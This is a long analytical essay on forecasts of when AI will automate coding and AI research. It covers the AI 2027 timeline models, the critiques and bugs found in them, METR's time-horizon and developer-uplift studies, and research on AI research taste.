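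The argument from infinity depends on how the horizon is defined. METR grades an AI on whether it succeeds at a task, regardless of how well people do. If success rates keep falling as tasks get longer, even an AI that outperforms everyone will have a finite horizon, as Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged. The argument also doesn't establish when the trend will bend. Filan asked whether somebody with different intuitions could just as legitimately put the bend in 2045. Lifland replied that forecasts will depend on intuition until people can agree on a trend to extrapolate. The 10% in the original model had simply seemed roughly reasonable to him.

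*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, June 2025), by a computational physicist who blogs under the name titotal, points out that if the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The curve therefore reaches infinity in under four years from any starting horizon, even a nanosecond. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. This result weakens the method's appeal, which is that it starts from a measurement.

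The past data are also consistent with very different forecasts. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three parameters, to METR's time-horizon results, and they matched about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached a few months. titotal also doubted that long tasks become progressively easier for AI, because language models learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for year-long ones.

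Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary but found titotal's alternative less plausible. He thought the case for superexponential growth was much stronger at long horizons, where going from 100 years to 1,000 looks easier than going from one day to ten. He would have liked more validation against data, but saw no way to get it without leaving out factors that clearly matter. He considered the model the least bad one available. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes.

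*The practical value of flawed models* defended using imperfect models, although its writer also distrusted the curve and had set its probability to about zero when trying out the simulation. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the critique's substance but thought it sometimes required too close a match with past data. His objection is reasonable, since a trend can bend in the future without having bent yet. But in that case the METR data don't support the bend, and the forecast rests on the conceptual argument.

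The assumed growth curve also affected forecasts in later versions. Lifland now puts about 90% on superexponential growth, with a wide range for its strength. When Kokotajlo switched his December 2025 settings to a pure exponential, the forecast for the automated coder moved back five years, to 2034. When he also assumed that the recent doubling time of about four months would last, the forecast was 2030.

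### Adding up the missing skills

Lifland put more weight on a second method, which he and Jurkovic call benchmarks and gaps. It starts from RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of realistic AI research engineering tasks such as speeding up code or training a model. People typically scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and the best AI result in early 2025 was about 0.6. The forecasters considered the benchmark saturated at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could average. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the AI scores, assuming a ceiling of about 2, and projected that AI would reach 1.5 in 2026.

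An AI with that score would still be far from replacing a programmer, so Lifland and Jurkovic listed the skills it would lack and estimated how many months each would take to acquire at the 2024 pace of progress. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch did the same.

| Still missing after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects, with tests supplied | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
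| Codebases of up to 500,000 lines and more | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The specialized work of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

These medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The median of the total is somewhat higher, because each estimate has a long tail of large values. The simulation then shortens the total time as AI begins to speed up research. Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder was December 2028, Jurkovic's was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032.

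Among specific skills, forecasters disagree most about working without tests. Lifland's range is 0.8 to 45 months. He thought an AI that could finish huge projects would already have had to cope with poor feedback, but he had also repeatedly seen AI do better on checkable benchmarks than in practice. Jurkovic looked at how far AI lagged on METR's "messier" tasks, which more closely resemble real work. On messier tasks of under an hour, AI's best success rate matched the rate it had reached on tidier tasks 15 months earlier. On longer tasks, the lag was only 7 months.

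titotal noticed that the curve fitted to RE-Bench never enters the simulation. The forecasters typed in their own ranges for the saturation date, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. When titotal fitted the curve without assuming a ceiling, it leveled off near the current scores, as if AI had almost finished improving. Lifland answered that reference solutions to the tasks already score 1.0, so a ceiling of around 0.5 makes no sense, and that adjusting a fit by judgment is legitimate. He is right about the ceiling. But the saturation date is then largely a judgment too, and Lifland conceded that the method might be better without RE-Bench. The remaining gaps are guesses about systems that didn't yet exist, and nobody could check them at the time.

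### Too much help from AI

Both methods overestimated how much AI would speed up its own development before the coder arrived. When titotal ran the simulation backward, it implied that help from AI made AI progress about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the effect was 3% to 30%.

In December 2025 the forecasters acknowledged a bug in this part of the code. The progress multiplier measures how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. In one of their examples it starts at 1.1 and reaches 8.5 with the superhuman coder. They had meant only the part above 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 halfway to the milestone. The code instead applied exponential growth to the whole multiplier, which gives 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the bug brought their median forward by about nine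 months. The intended formula would also have avoided titotal's mismatch, because its multiplier approaches 1 going back in time and never falls below it.

The first model also left out diminishing returns, the fact that each improvement leaves fewer easy ones to find. It assumed that an AI that doubles the speed of research today would keep software improving twice as fast forever. Lifland's extreme example is an AI that speeds up research a millionfold when algorithms are already almost as good as they can be. It would transform research today, but it would make hardly any progress in its own time. Correcting this in his May 2025 revision added 13 months to the time-horizon median and 8 to the other. With some smaller changes, the medians moved to February 2029 and March 2030.

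With median settings and superexponential growth, the rebuilt model of December 2025 moved the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two years of this five-year delay to the smaller effect of AI help, and about one year each to slower growth in compute and staff, the need for experiment compute, and revised estimates of other inputs. The forecasters say changes to their modeling moved their views more than new evidence about AI did.

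### A test suite that ran out of hard tasks

By March 2026, METR was running short of hard enough tasks. That month it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautioned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

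Longer tasks are hard to add. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of the suite, asked why METR didn't simply pay for them. A METR employee replied that money wasn't the only obstacle. METR had built a set of long tasks with the research group Epoch, but the set was less representative than the existing tasks, and AI had apparently solved part of it before it was finished.

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) have questioned whether every doubling of the time horizon is an equal gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they reanalyzed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,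 although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential trend. They also note that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks because it had no usable human times.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler, examined the effect of such uncertainties. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human task times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. That error is tolerable for forecasting when the coder will arrive. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or four to five months at recent rates, which is far less than the uncertainty about what horizon the coder needs. The trend itself could be distorted if METR used more skilled people on the longer tasks, which Kokotajlo had also worried about. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

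METR extended its measurements of time horizons in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an updated evaluation. Kokotajlo had feared that METR would give up measuring horizons by 2027. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

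A time horizon of one week at 50% reliability would be about eight hours at 80%, if the old fivefold ratio still holds. Without any speedup from AI, the exponential curve of April 2025 gives about five hours for autumn 2026, and the superexponential curve gives about nine. The measurements are too imprecise to distinguish the two curves. From eight hours, Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months is five doublings away, or about 18 months at the current rate, and Lifland's threshold of 10 years is 11 doublings away, or more than three years. The trend has held up well, but the time horizon needed to replace human programmers is nearly as uncertain as before.

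### Experiments with working programmers

Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he would much rather extrapolate coding uplift if the data existed. Extrapolating uplift avoids the question of how artificial tasks relate to real work. METR has run two experiments to measure uplift.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial at METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from large projects they had worked on for about five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

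The researchers warned against generalizing from this. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict quality standards. The developers also knew them very well, which left less for AI to contribute, and fewer than half of the developers had used the main AI coding tool before. The gap between what developers believed and what happened is probably the more lasting result, because forecasters now rely heavily on programmers' own estimates.

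METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to help. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among the ten developers who returned from the first study and 4% less among the newcomers, uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04. Both confidence intervals included zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

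METR (2026) considers even these results unreliable, mainly because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he or she avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, the kind of task that AI speeds up most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once while doing other work, so it was unclear how many hours to count for each task.

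METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates an overall speed-up of 6%, or about 20% under assumptions about the missing tasks and developers that deliberately favor a higher figure. METR expects the selection problems to grow as AI improves.

Surveys are cheaper than trials and don't require anyone to work without AI. In May, METR (2026) published a survey that asked separately how much faster people worked with AI and how much more valuable their output was. But METR warned that respondents have trouble answering complicated quantitative questions accurately, as the 2025 trial had already shown.

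### Coding uplift and revenue as anchors

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began using uplift anyway. The simplest version of the method needs an estimate of current uplift, its growth rate, and the level of uplift that corresponds to an automated coder. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1.

Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2. He treated the 1.04 from METR's second experiment as something like a lower bound, and also considered an April survey of Anthropic staff that averaged 4. He assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months and that the automated coder arrives when uplift reaches 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That is 21 months, which puts the automated coder around May 2028.

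| Change to Kokotajlo's figures | Months from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Current uplift is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift is 1.5 | 26 | October 2028 |
| Current uplift is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling takes 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |
| Required uplift is 10 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Required uplift is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
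| Required uplift is 100 | 33 | May 2029 |

The required level matters much less here than it did for time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds only four months. The present level matters more, especially if it is close to 1.

The growth rate comes mostly from Anthropic's surveys, in which average uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and then to 5 because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected slower growth. He agreed that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argued that this hardly affects the growth rate unless the bias has been growing.

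That depends on the kind of bias. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed their uplift was about 1.25 when it was about 0.84, an overestimate by a factor of 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were off by the same factor in both surveys, their uplift rose from 0.84 to 2.7. That is still a large increase, but it starts below 1, so it can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Whether Anthropic's staff are that far off is unknown.

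The forecasters' other new anchor is revenue. They relate the leading AI company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and find that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. They then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first develops an automated coder. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it has less to do with programming and also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company devotes to customers. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and the forecasters expected this to slow to five- to sevenfold a year.

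Kokotajlo was struck that his estimates based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. He chose the inputs before calculating the dates. But he chose all three sets of inputs himself, with a settled view of AI progress, and the forecasters acknowledge that they may have unknowingly steered toward their existing beliefs.

### Revised dates and the forecasters' own grades

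| Date of forecast | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | Lifland's two models: August 2027 and December 2028; his own median: 2030 |
| April 2025 | SC | Own medians of Jurkovic and FutureSearch: 2028 and 2033 |
| May 2025 | SC | Lifland's two models: February 2029 and March 2030 |
| December 2025 | AC | Lifland's settings: late 2030; his own median: mid-2032 |
| December 2025 | AC | Kokotajlo's settings: about 2029 |
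| August 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo's figures in the simple uplift model: May 2028 |
| August 2026 | AC | Halstead: 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |

The dates moved later through 2025 but had moved earlier by 2026, with a slight further shift between April and August. Because the automated coder is the easier milestone, the delay in December 2025 was larger than it appears in the table. The August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it down.

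Lifland still expects the coder to arrive later than his model predicts, though the gap is smaller than it was in April 2025. He also expects shortages of training data to cause some delay. When a reader pointed out in August that his forecasts and Kokotajlo's weren't converging as the dates approached, he agreed that this was somewhat concerning. They work together and see much the same evidence, so they disagree mostly about how to interpret it.

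In August 2026 the forecasters compared *AI 2027* with actual events and judged that progress was running at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Uplift lags more than most of the other measures, partly because the forecasters now think it started lower than they had assumed.

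The forecasters rated their description of early 2026, "Coding Automation", as very accurate. They rated mid-2026 as less accurate because China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, as the scenario predicted it would. The largest numerical error was in public attention to AI, which doesn't directly affect how fast AI improves. The forecasters chose the measures and graded themselves, and the single percentage doesn't show how much the results varied. The grades also cover only the period before the first milestone, so they don't test the predicted gaps between milestones.

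### Coding progress and the order of the milestones

A faster coding trend brings the superhuman coder closer but doesn't necessarily change the time between that milestone and the superhuman AI researcher. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading AI company, and Lifland gave it a 20% chance of already matching the best. These estimates don't come from the time-horizon data or from RE-Bench. In December 2025 Kokotajlo likewise guessed that AI would have about median taste by the time it sped up coding tenfold, and he checked that his settings for the model were consistent with that guess.

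METR's November 2026 evaluation is a little more informative because it includes work that is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI remains weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. Companies can train AI on code by rewarding it when automatic tests pass, but there is no such test for whether a research direction was worth choosing. This fits the forecasters' view that AI will automate coding before AI research.

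AI's lead in coding over research is weaker evidence for a long gap between the coder and AI researcher milestones. If poor judgment also holds AI back on a company's badly specified programming work, the coder will be late too, and the two milestones could arrive close together even though AI has been far better at coding than at research for years.

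## Why choosing experiments is expected to be automated after coding

In two sentences of *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that AI will automate implementing experiments before it automates choosing them. AI has a great deal of existing code to learn from, and companies can create more practice material for coding because code is easier to evaluate than a choice of experiment. AI systems in early 2025 were also already more helpful with coding than with choosing experiments.

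*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique from April 2025, objects that dividing AI research into implementation and selection leaves out much of the work. People at AI companies also collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test new models for safety. Lifland replied that the milestones should cover everything researchers and engineers do to make AI better at AI research, except perhaps data collection. He admitted that he hadn't put much effort into defining the range of work they cover. The critic still accepted the order, and expected skill at choosing experiments to emerge well after skill at implementing them.

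### Training with and without an answer key

Language models first learn by predicting text, including enormous amounts of code. Companies then improve them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

Suppose the task is to write the code for residual connections, where each layer returns f(x) + x. One test replaces f with a function that always returns zero, so a correct layer should return its input unchanged. The model writes 16 versions, and 4 of them pass all the tests. With one point for a pass and none for a failure, the average score is 0.25. The passing versions score 0.75 above the average and the failing ones 0.25 below it, and training adjusts the model in proportion to these differences. This takes minutes, and the company can repeat it with thousands of other tasks.

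If all 16 versions fail, they get the same score and the model learns nothing. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) therefore expect companies to start by training the model on data from professionals doing the job, so that it succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to work.

Suppose nobody has tried residual connections yet, and the model has to choose which of 16 possible changes to the network deserves a large experiment. To grade its choice properly, the company would have to test all 16 at full size, because cheaper trials can mislead. Residual connections help mainly in networks with many layers, so a trial on a shallow network might have made a very good idea look poor.

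The company could ask experienced researchers to grade the answer instead, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. When Anthropic built a benchmark of AI safety research proposals, it looked for cases where researchers agreed, and still estimated that experienced researchers match the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time.

Good examples of research choices are also scarcer than good examples of code. Public code repositories contain finished programs along with years of corrections to them. Research papers mostly report experiments that worked, and seldom mention the ideas a team considered and dropped. An AI company's internal records would be more useful, but they are far smaller than the world's stock of code.

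### What a superhuman coder might still lack

Kokotajlo and Lifland ask what a company with a superhuman coder (SC) would still need to build a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). They estimate how long each possible requirement would take to meet if people did all the work, with a fixed staff and a fixed supply of chips.

| What is missing | Probability | Human-only time (80% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the first SC is already an SAR, or very close | 15% | None |
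| New training environments that cost no more compute than the SC's | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
| New training environments that cost much more compute | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |
| A scientific advance | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |

The 15% chance of no gap reflects how poorly people predict which skills will be hard for AI. Moravec's paradox is the best-known example, since machines could play chess and do algebra long before they could walk well. AI might gain research judgment as it gains coding skill. A great engineer and a great scientist might plan the same way, be equally good at noticing when they are stuck, and differ mainly in what they know.

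If a superhuman coder can't yet choose experiments well, it may lack practice. It could get that practice through reinforcement learning in training environments, which are simulated workplaces. A company might put the AI in charge of a team of superhuman coders and ask it to replicate a paper or beat the best published result on some problem. It could also take a model whose training data ended six months earlier and ask it to predict the most promising breakthroughs since then. If these environments cost no more to run than the coder's did, people would mostly need to design, build and test them. But the AI might need to practice on large research projects that take years of its own working time, while the coder's projects took only months. The company would then have to wait for better algorithms to make the training affordable.

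A scientific obstacle would be harder to plan around. Scientists may have to learn from much less data than engineers do, and that ability may depend more on a model's architecture and learning algorithm than on the tasks it trains on. Or judging research may differ so much from checking code that companies need a new training method. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect overcoming such a barrier to take years, but not decades. As an example, they say game-playing AI took "about a decade" to get from AlphaGo to the far more data-efficient EfficientZero. It actually took about six years, from 2016 to 2021, which is closer to their own estimate of five.

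Excluding the 15%, they give a median of 4 years and an 80% range of 1.5 to 10. The median fits the table, but the upper end looks low. Weighting the three ranges by their probabilities puts the 90th percentile at about 13 years, and elsewhere in the same document they give it as 20.

Their forecast shortens these 4 years to about 4 months because it assumes that AI makes algorithmic progress 5 times faster at the start of the gap and 25 times faster at the end. FutureSearch's forecasters expected between 6 and 7 months. Kokotajlo and Lifland think most barriers that could prevent an AI researcher from being developed in 2027 would also prevent a coder, so a coder arriving as early as March 2027, as they assume, would suggest that few barriers remain.

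### Months of work on checkable software

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has tested how much AI can do when its work is easy to check. In early 2026 he gave publicly available models two software projects, each of which would take one person 3 to 30 years. He spent an hour or two writing guidance and occasionally had to remind the AI of its priorities or tell it to keep going. By his estimate, it completed 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work. One resulting program came close to a large commercial product or beat it in some respects, but it lacked features and had bugs. The code quality was low.

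He put the 50% time horizon for such work at between a month and several years, if checking is easy and inexpensive and the task doesn't need new ideas. That is about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks; he had expected it to be 4 times. He thought the horizon for tasks picked at random from AI companies' work was a half to a third of METR's figure. By these estimates, the horizon for easily checked projects was 40 to 60 times the horizon for ordinary company work.

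The AI did much worse when Greenblatt asked it to improve a part of AI development that was already well optimized. He estimated that it made as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. It was bad at finding ideas, deciding which ones to investigate and dividing its time between them. It mostly made small adjustments, and it spent a lot of time waiting for runs to finish.

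This task was also easy to check, so a lack of feedback can't explain the poor result. It is only one task, judged by one person, but it supports the order in which Kokotajlo and Lifland place the two skills. It also casts some doubt on their explanation, because choosing experiments seems to be hard for AI even when a program can score the outcome.

Greenblatt thinks AI has quite bad taste and judgment in many fields, and that both are improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. He suggests one reason is that, outside the fields where companies use a lot of reinforcement learning, taste comes mostly from the initial training on text, and he thinks that training progresses at perhaps a half to a third of the overall pace. In April 2026 he judged that, at the current rate, AI was at least several years from matching top experts' research taste.

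Checks can help AI both in training and on the job, where the finished model can write its own tests. Greenblatt's impression is that checks on the job help more. When a company can score a task in training but the AI can't check its own work later, the AI seems to perform more like it does on uncheckable tasks than on fully checkable ones.

If he is right, new training environments for research may achieve less than the success with code suggests. A company can test a model on old research questions because it already knows the answers, but on a new project the AI has no known answer to check its work against.

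A commenter on the Redwood Research post thought AI succeeded on the largest projects mainly because they are easy to divide. When the goal is to reproduce an existing program, someone with only a few days can pick one failing test, look up how the original program behaves, fix the code and leave. A large team of such people could finish the project without anyone understanding the whole. The AI's horizon might be only a few days or a week if it is measured by how long each person would need to stay.

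Greenblatt broadly agreed, and added that AI is extremely good at working out the state of a project from clear notes. Research is probably harder to divide, because whoever chooses the sixth experiment has to understand why the first five failed, and better scoring wouldn't change that.

By his account, rather little AI research is easy to check and needs no new ideas. Examples include writing an efficient version of an experiment from a precise specification, building some internal tools, and running some experiments with prompts. Most research either needs expensive runs to evaluate or takes judgment to devise and interpret. But he believes much current progress comes from fairly unexciting research, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste could speed up progress a lot. With moderately better taste, AI might carry out months of such work alone while people supplied the ideas. A company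 could get much of the benefit of automated research this way before it had an SAR.

### Experiments as scored predictions

Some research judgments can be checked automatically. An AI can predict an experiment's result, and a program can score the prediction once the company has run the experiment. Kokotajlo and Lifland include this among the tasks that might train an SAR. Any experiment a company has already run could also be used, as long as the model hasn't seen the result.

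A superhuman coder could write new experiments for this purpose almost without limit, but running them takes compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the leading company to have the equivalent of ten million H100 chips in 2027. Ten thousand experiments that each use one chip for a day would occupy all those chips for less than two minutes, but if each used 10,000 chips for a month, they would take 300 days. So the company could collect many scores for small experiments but few for large ones, where a bad choice wastes the most compute.

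Predicting results is also only part of choosing experiments. An AI might correctly predict that fifty dull ideas will fail and still have no good ideas of its own. It would also need to judge how valuable a result would be, and whether an experiment that used fewer resources could answer the same question. Scored predictions therefore weaken the claim that research choices provide no training signal, but they don't make research as easy to practice as coding.

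### Whether coding needs the same judgment

In a follow-up to the time-horizon study by Kwa and colleagues, METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that pass the automatic tests in a widely used benchmark. Some changes broke unrelated code or ignored the project's conventions, and others didn't really fix the bug.

Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that many of a superhuman coder's tasks, such as capturing the managing scientist's intent in secure, clean code, are also hard to score. They infer that the company must have found some way to teach the coder these tasks, and that the same method may work for research "with a bit of extra tinkering".

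*Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* summarizes a discussion in which Lifland goes further. He thinks coding may have a large advantage on tasks that take a few hours. But a test at the end of a months-long project doesn't show whether a decision in the second week was sensible, and long projects often have vague goals. He therefore expects AI to automate coding "not that much before other fuzzier skills". This is compatible with his forecast, in which work that would take humans alone four years takes four months.

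Erdil and colleagues expect full automation of software engineering to come much later. Engineers have to work for customers who can't specify exactly what they want, keep code easy to maintain, and avoid early decisions that cause trouble later. These skills are hard to grade automatically. They think full automation will require an AI that can serve as a drop-in remote worker, and that AI will probably have taken over a large share of white-collar work by then. Software engineering would be one of the first white-collar jobs AI starts to automate but one of the last it automates fully. They note that programmers still have jobs even though compilers already produce nearly all machine code.

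Their company, Mechanize, aims to supply the richer training environments they say AI lacks, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. They also set a higher bar than the SC definition, requiring that technology companies no longer need anyone with software expertise, even to plan features or coordinate teams. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as coding, because an SC doesn't have to come up with research ideas or set priorities. But it does have to write maintainable code and avoid decisions that cause trouble later.

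Greenblatt pointed out in the same discussion that each milestone depends on the AI's weakest relevant skill. An SC has to outdo the best engineers at every kind of research engineering, including whichever kind AI learns last. If AI masters most coding in 2026, the last difficult part in 2028 and top-level research taste in 2029, the milestones are one year apart, even though AI mastered most coding three years before research taste.

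An AI that gains the last skills needed to automate coding may also gain research judgment, depending on how well skills transfer. Lifland expects an AI that can pursue goals over long periods in varied situations to keep much of that ability in other fields. He also thinks an AI that learns from very little data could learn a new field quickly. He was discussing the step from AI research to other work, but his reasons apply at least as well to the shorter step from coding to research. Greenblatt expects full automation to arrive in nearly all fields at about the same time, leaving aside vision and physical tasks.

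There is little evidence for this in existing models. Erdil and colleagues observe that models trained with reinforcement learning tend to be very good at the narrow tasks they practiced and poor at others, and Greenblatt doesn't think taste currently transfers well between fields. However, Lifland's argument is about an AI that has already mastered long, vague projects, and such an AI may generalize better than its predecessors. Erdil and colleagues also expect models to become more general as their training environments become richer and more varied.

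A middle position is that AI will acquire ordinary research judgment when it automates coding, and exceptional judgment later. Thomas Kwa's model at METR leaves out this later improvement in judgment, or "research taste", so it can't be used to predict a gap between the automated coder (AC) and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The AI Futures Project's model can be used to predict this gap, which depends on how good AI's research taste is when the AC arrives, how quickly it improves after that, and how much automated coding speeds up research. The better the taste is when the AC arrives, the sooner the SAR follows.

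AI was more useful for coding than for research judgment in 2025, but that doesn't show how far its research judgment lagged behind its coding. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* points out that tasks that are easy to measure are probably also easy to train on, so researchers have the least data on the skills that AI finds hardest. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* says that ability at hard-to-check tasks may build up unnoticed and then appear suddenly. For example, if the share of a model's research ideas worth trying rises from 1% to 10%, that is a tenfold improvement, but a busy researcher still has little reason to ask the model for ideas.

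The forecasters' latest dates imply only a short gap between the AC and the SAR. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that the SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029. An SAR must also qualify as an AC, so if no company had an AC when they wrote, an SAR in 2027 would follow the first AC by little more than a year at most. They moved their dates earlier after METR estimated how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress, but that estimate doesn't measure research taste.

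## Tests of whether AI can choose and interpret research

A direct test of research taste would put an AI in charge of a research program. The AI and a group of human researchers would each get the same compute, the same programmers and several months, and the side that improved its models more would win. Using the same programmers would prevent the AI from winning just by coding faster.

Such a test would take a lot of time or compute because luck affects the results. Suppose each big decision takes three months to play out, and a very good research director's decisions succeed 30% of the time while a mediocre one's succeed 20% of the time. Telling the two apart reliably would take nearly 300 decisions from each, or more than 70 years for a director who makes one at a time. A company could test many decisions at once, but it would have to spend compute on hundreds of large projects to find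 out which director chooses better.

Published tests therefore measure only parts of the skill. In most of them, the AI predicts which of two ideas will work better, chooses which experiment to run next, or predicts which proposal experienced researchers would prefer. Replicating a published paper takes a lot of engineering but little research taste, because the paper already supplies the question, the method and the comparison. RE-Bench, which the forecasters used to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive, likewise gives the AI a goal and a score. Open-ended projects, such as Ryan Greenblatt's, are closer to real research because the AI decides how to spend its time.

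### Predicting which idea will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues gave AI systems descriptions of two research ideas, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules, and asked which would perform better. They took each pair from a single conference paper that tested both ideas, and counted the better idea as the one that won on more of the paper's benchmarks. At least one idea in each test pair had appeared after the AI's training data ended, so the AI couldn't just remember the result.

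Ordinary language models did poorly. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose correctly 51.9% of the time, and reasoning models such as o3 did about as well, even when they could look up earlier papers. After training on 6,000 older pairs, labeled only with which idea had won, GPT-4.1 chose correctly 77% of the time.

| Who made the prediction | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 without extra training | 1,585 from several fields | 51.9% |
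| GPT-4.1 trained on past results | The same 1,585 | 77.0% |
| GPT-4.1 trained on past results | 45 on language models and related topics | 64.4% |
| Majority vote of five experts | The same 45 | 48.9% |
| Best of the five experts on each topic | The same 45 | 60.0% |
| GPT-4.1 trained on past results | Unpublished ideas | 63.6% |

The human comparison group was 25 researchers, five for each of five topics. About two-thirds had published on their assigned topic. They spent an average of nine minutes on each prediction, and their majority vote did no better than chance.

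With only 45 pairs, each of these scores has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The trained system got 29 pairs right, compared with 22 for the majority vote and 27 (60%) for the best experts. Wen and colleagues present the experts' score as a ceiling on human performance, since they picked the best expert on each topic after seeing the scores. But that score is not evidence of skill, because the best of five people guessing at random on nine pairs would average about 69%.

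This leaves two explanations. People may have much less research taste than they think, in which case an AI wouldn't need much to match them. Or their taste may lie in things this test leaves out, such as finding a good question, running a small trial first, or noticing that a strange result matters. The second seems more likely for the best researchers, who rarely have to decide in nine minutes from two short descriptions. In either case, beating these experts at one task doesn't make the system a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

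The scoring also made the task somewhat harder for the AI than for the people. Wen and colleagues asked the AI about each pair twice, swapping the order of the ideas, and marked it wrong if its answers were inconsistent. An AI that guessed at random both times would score 25%, so untrained GPT-4.1's score of about 50% may reflect some ability.

Even imperfect predictions save compute. If a company tests both ideas in each of 100 pairs, it needs 200 experiments to find the 100 better ideas. If it tests only the idea that a 77%-accurate system picks from each pair, it finds 77 of them with 100 experiments. That is 54% more good ideas per unit of compute, assuming every experiment uses the same amount. At 64.4% accuracy, the gain is 29%.

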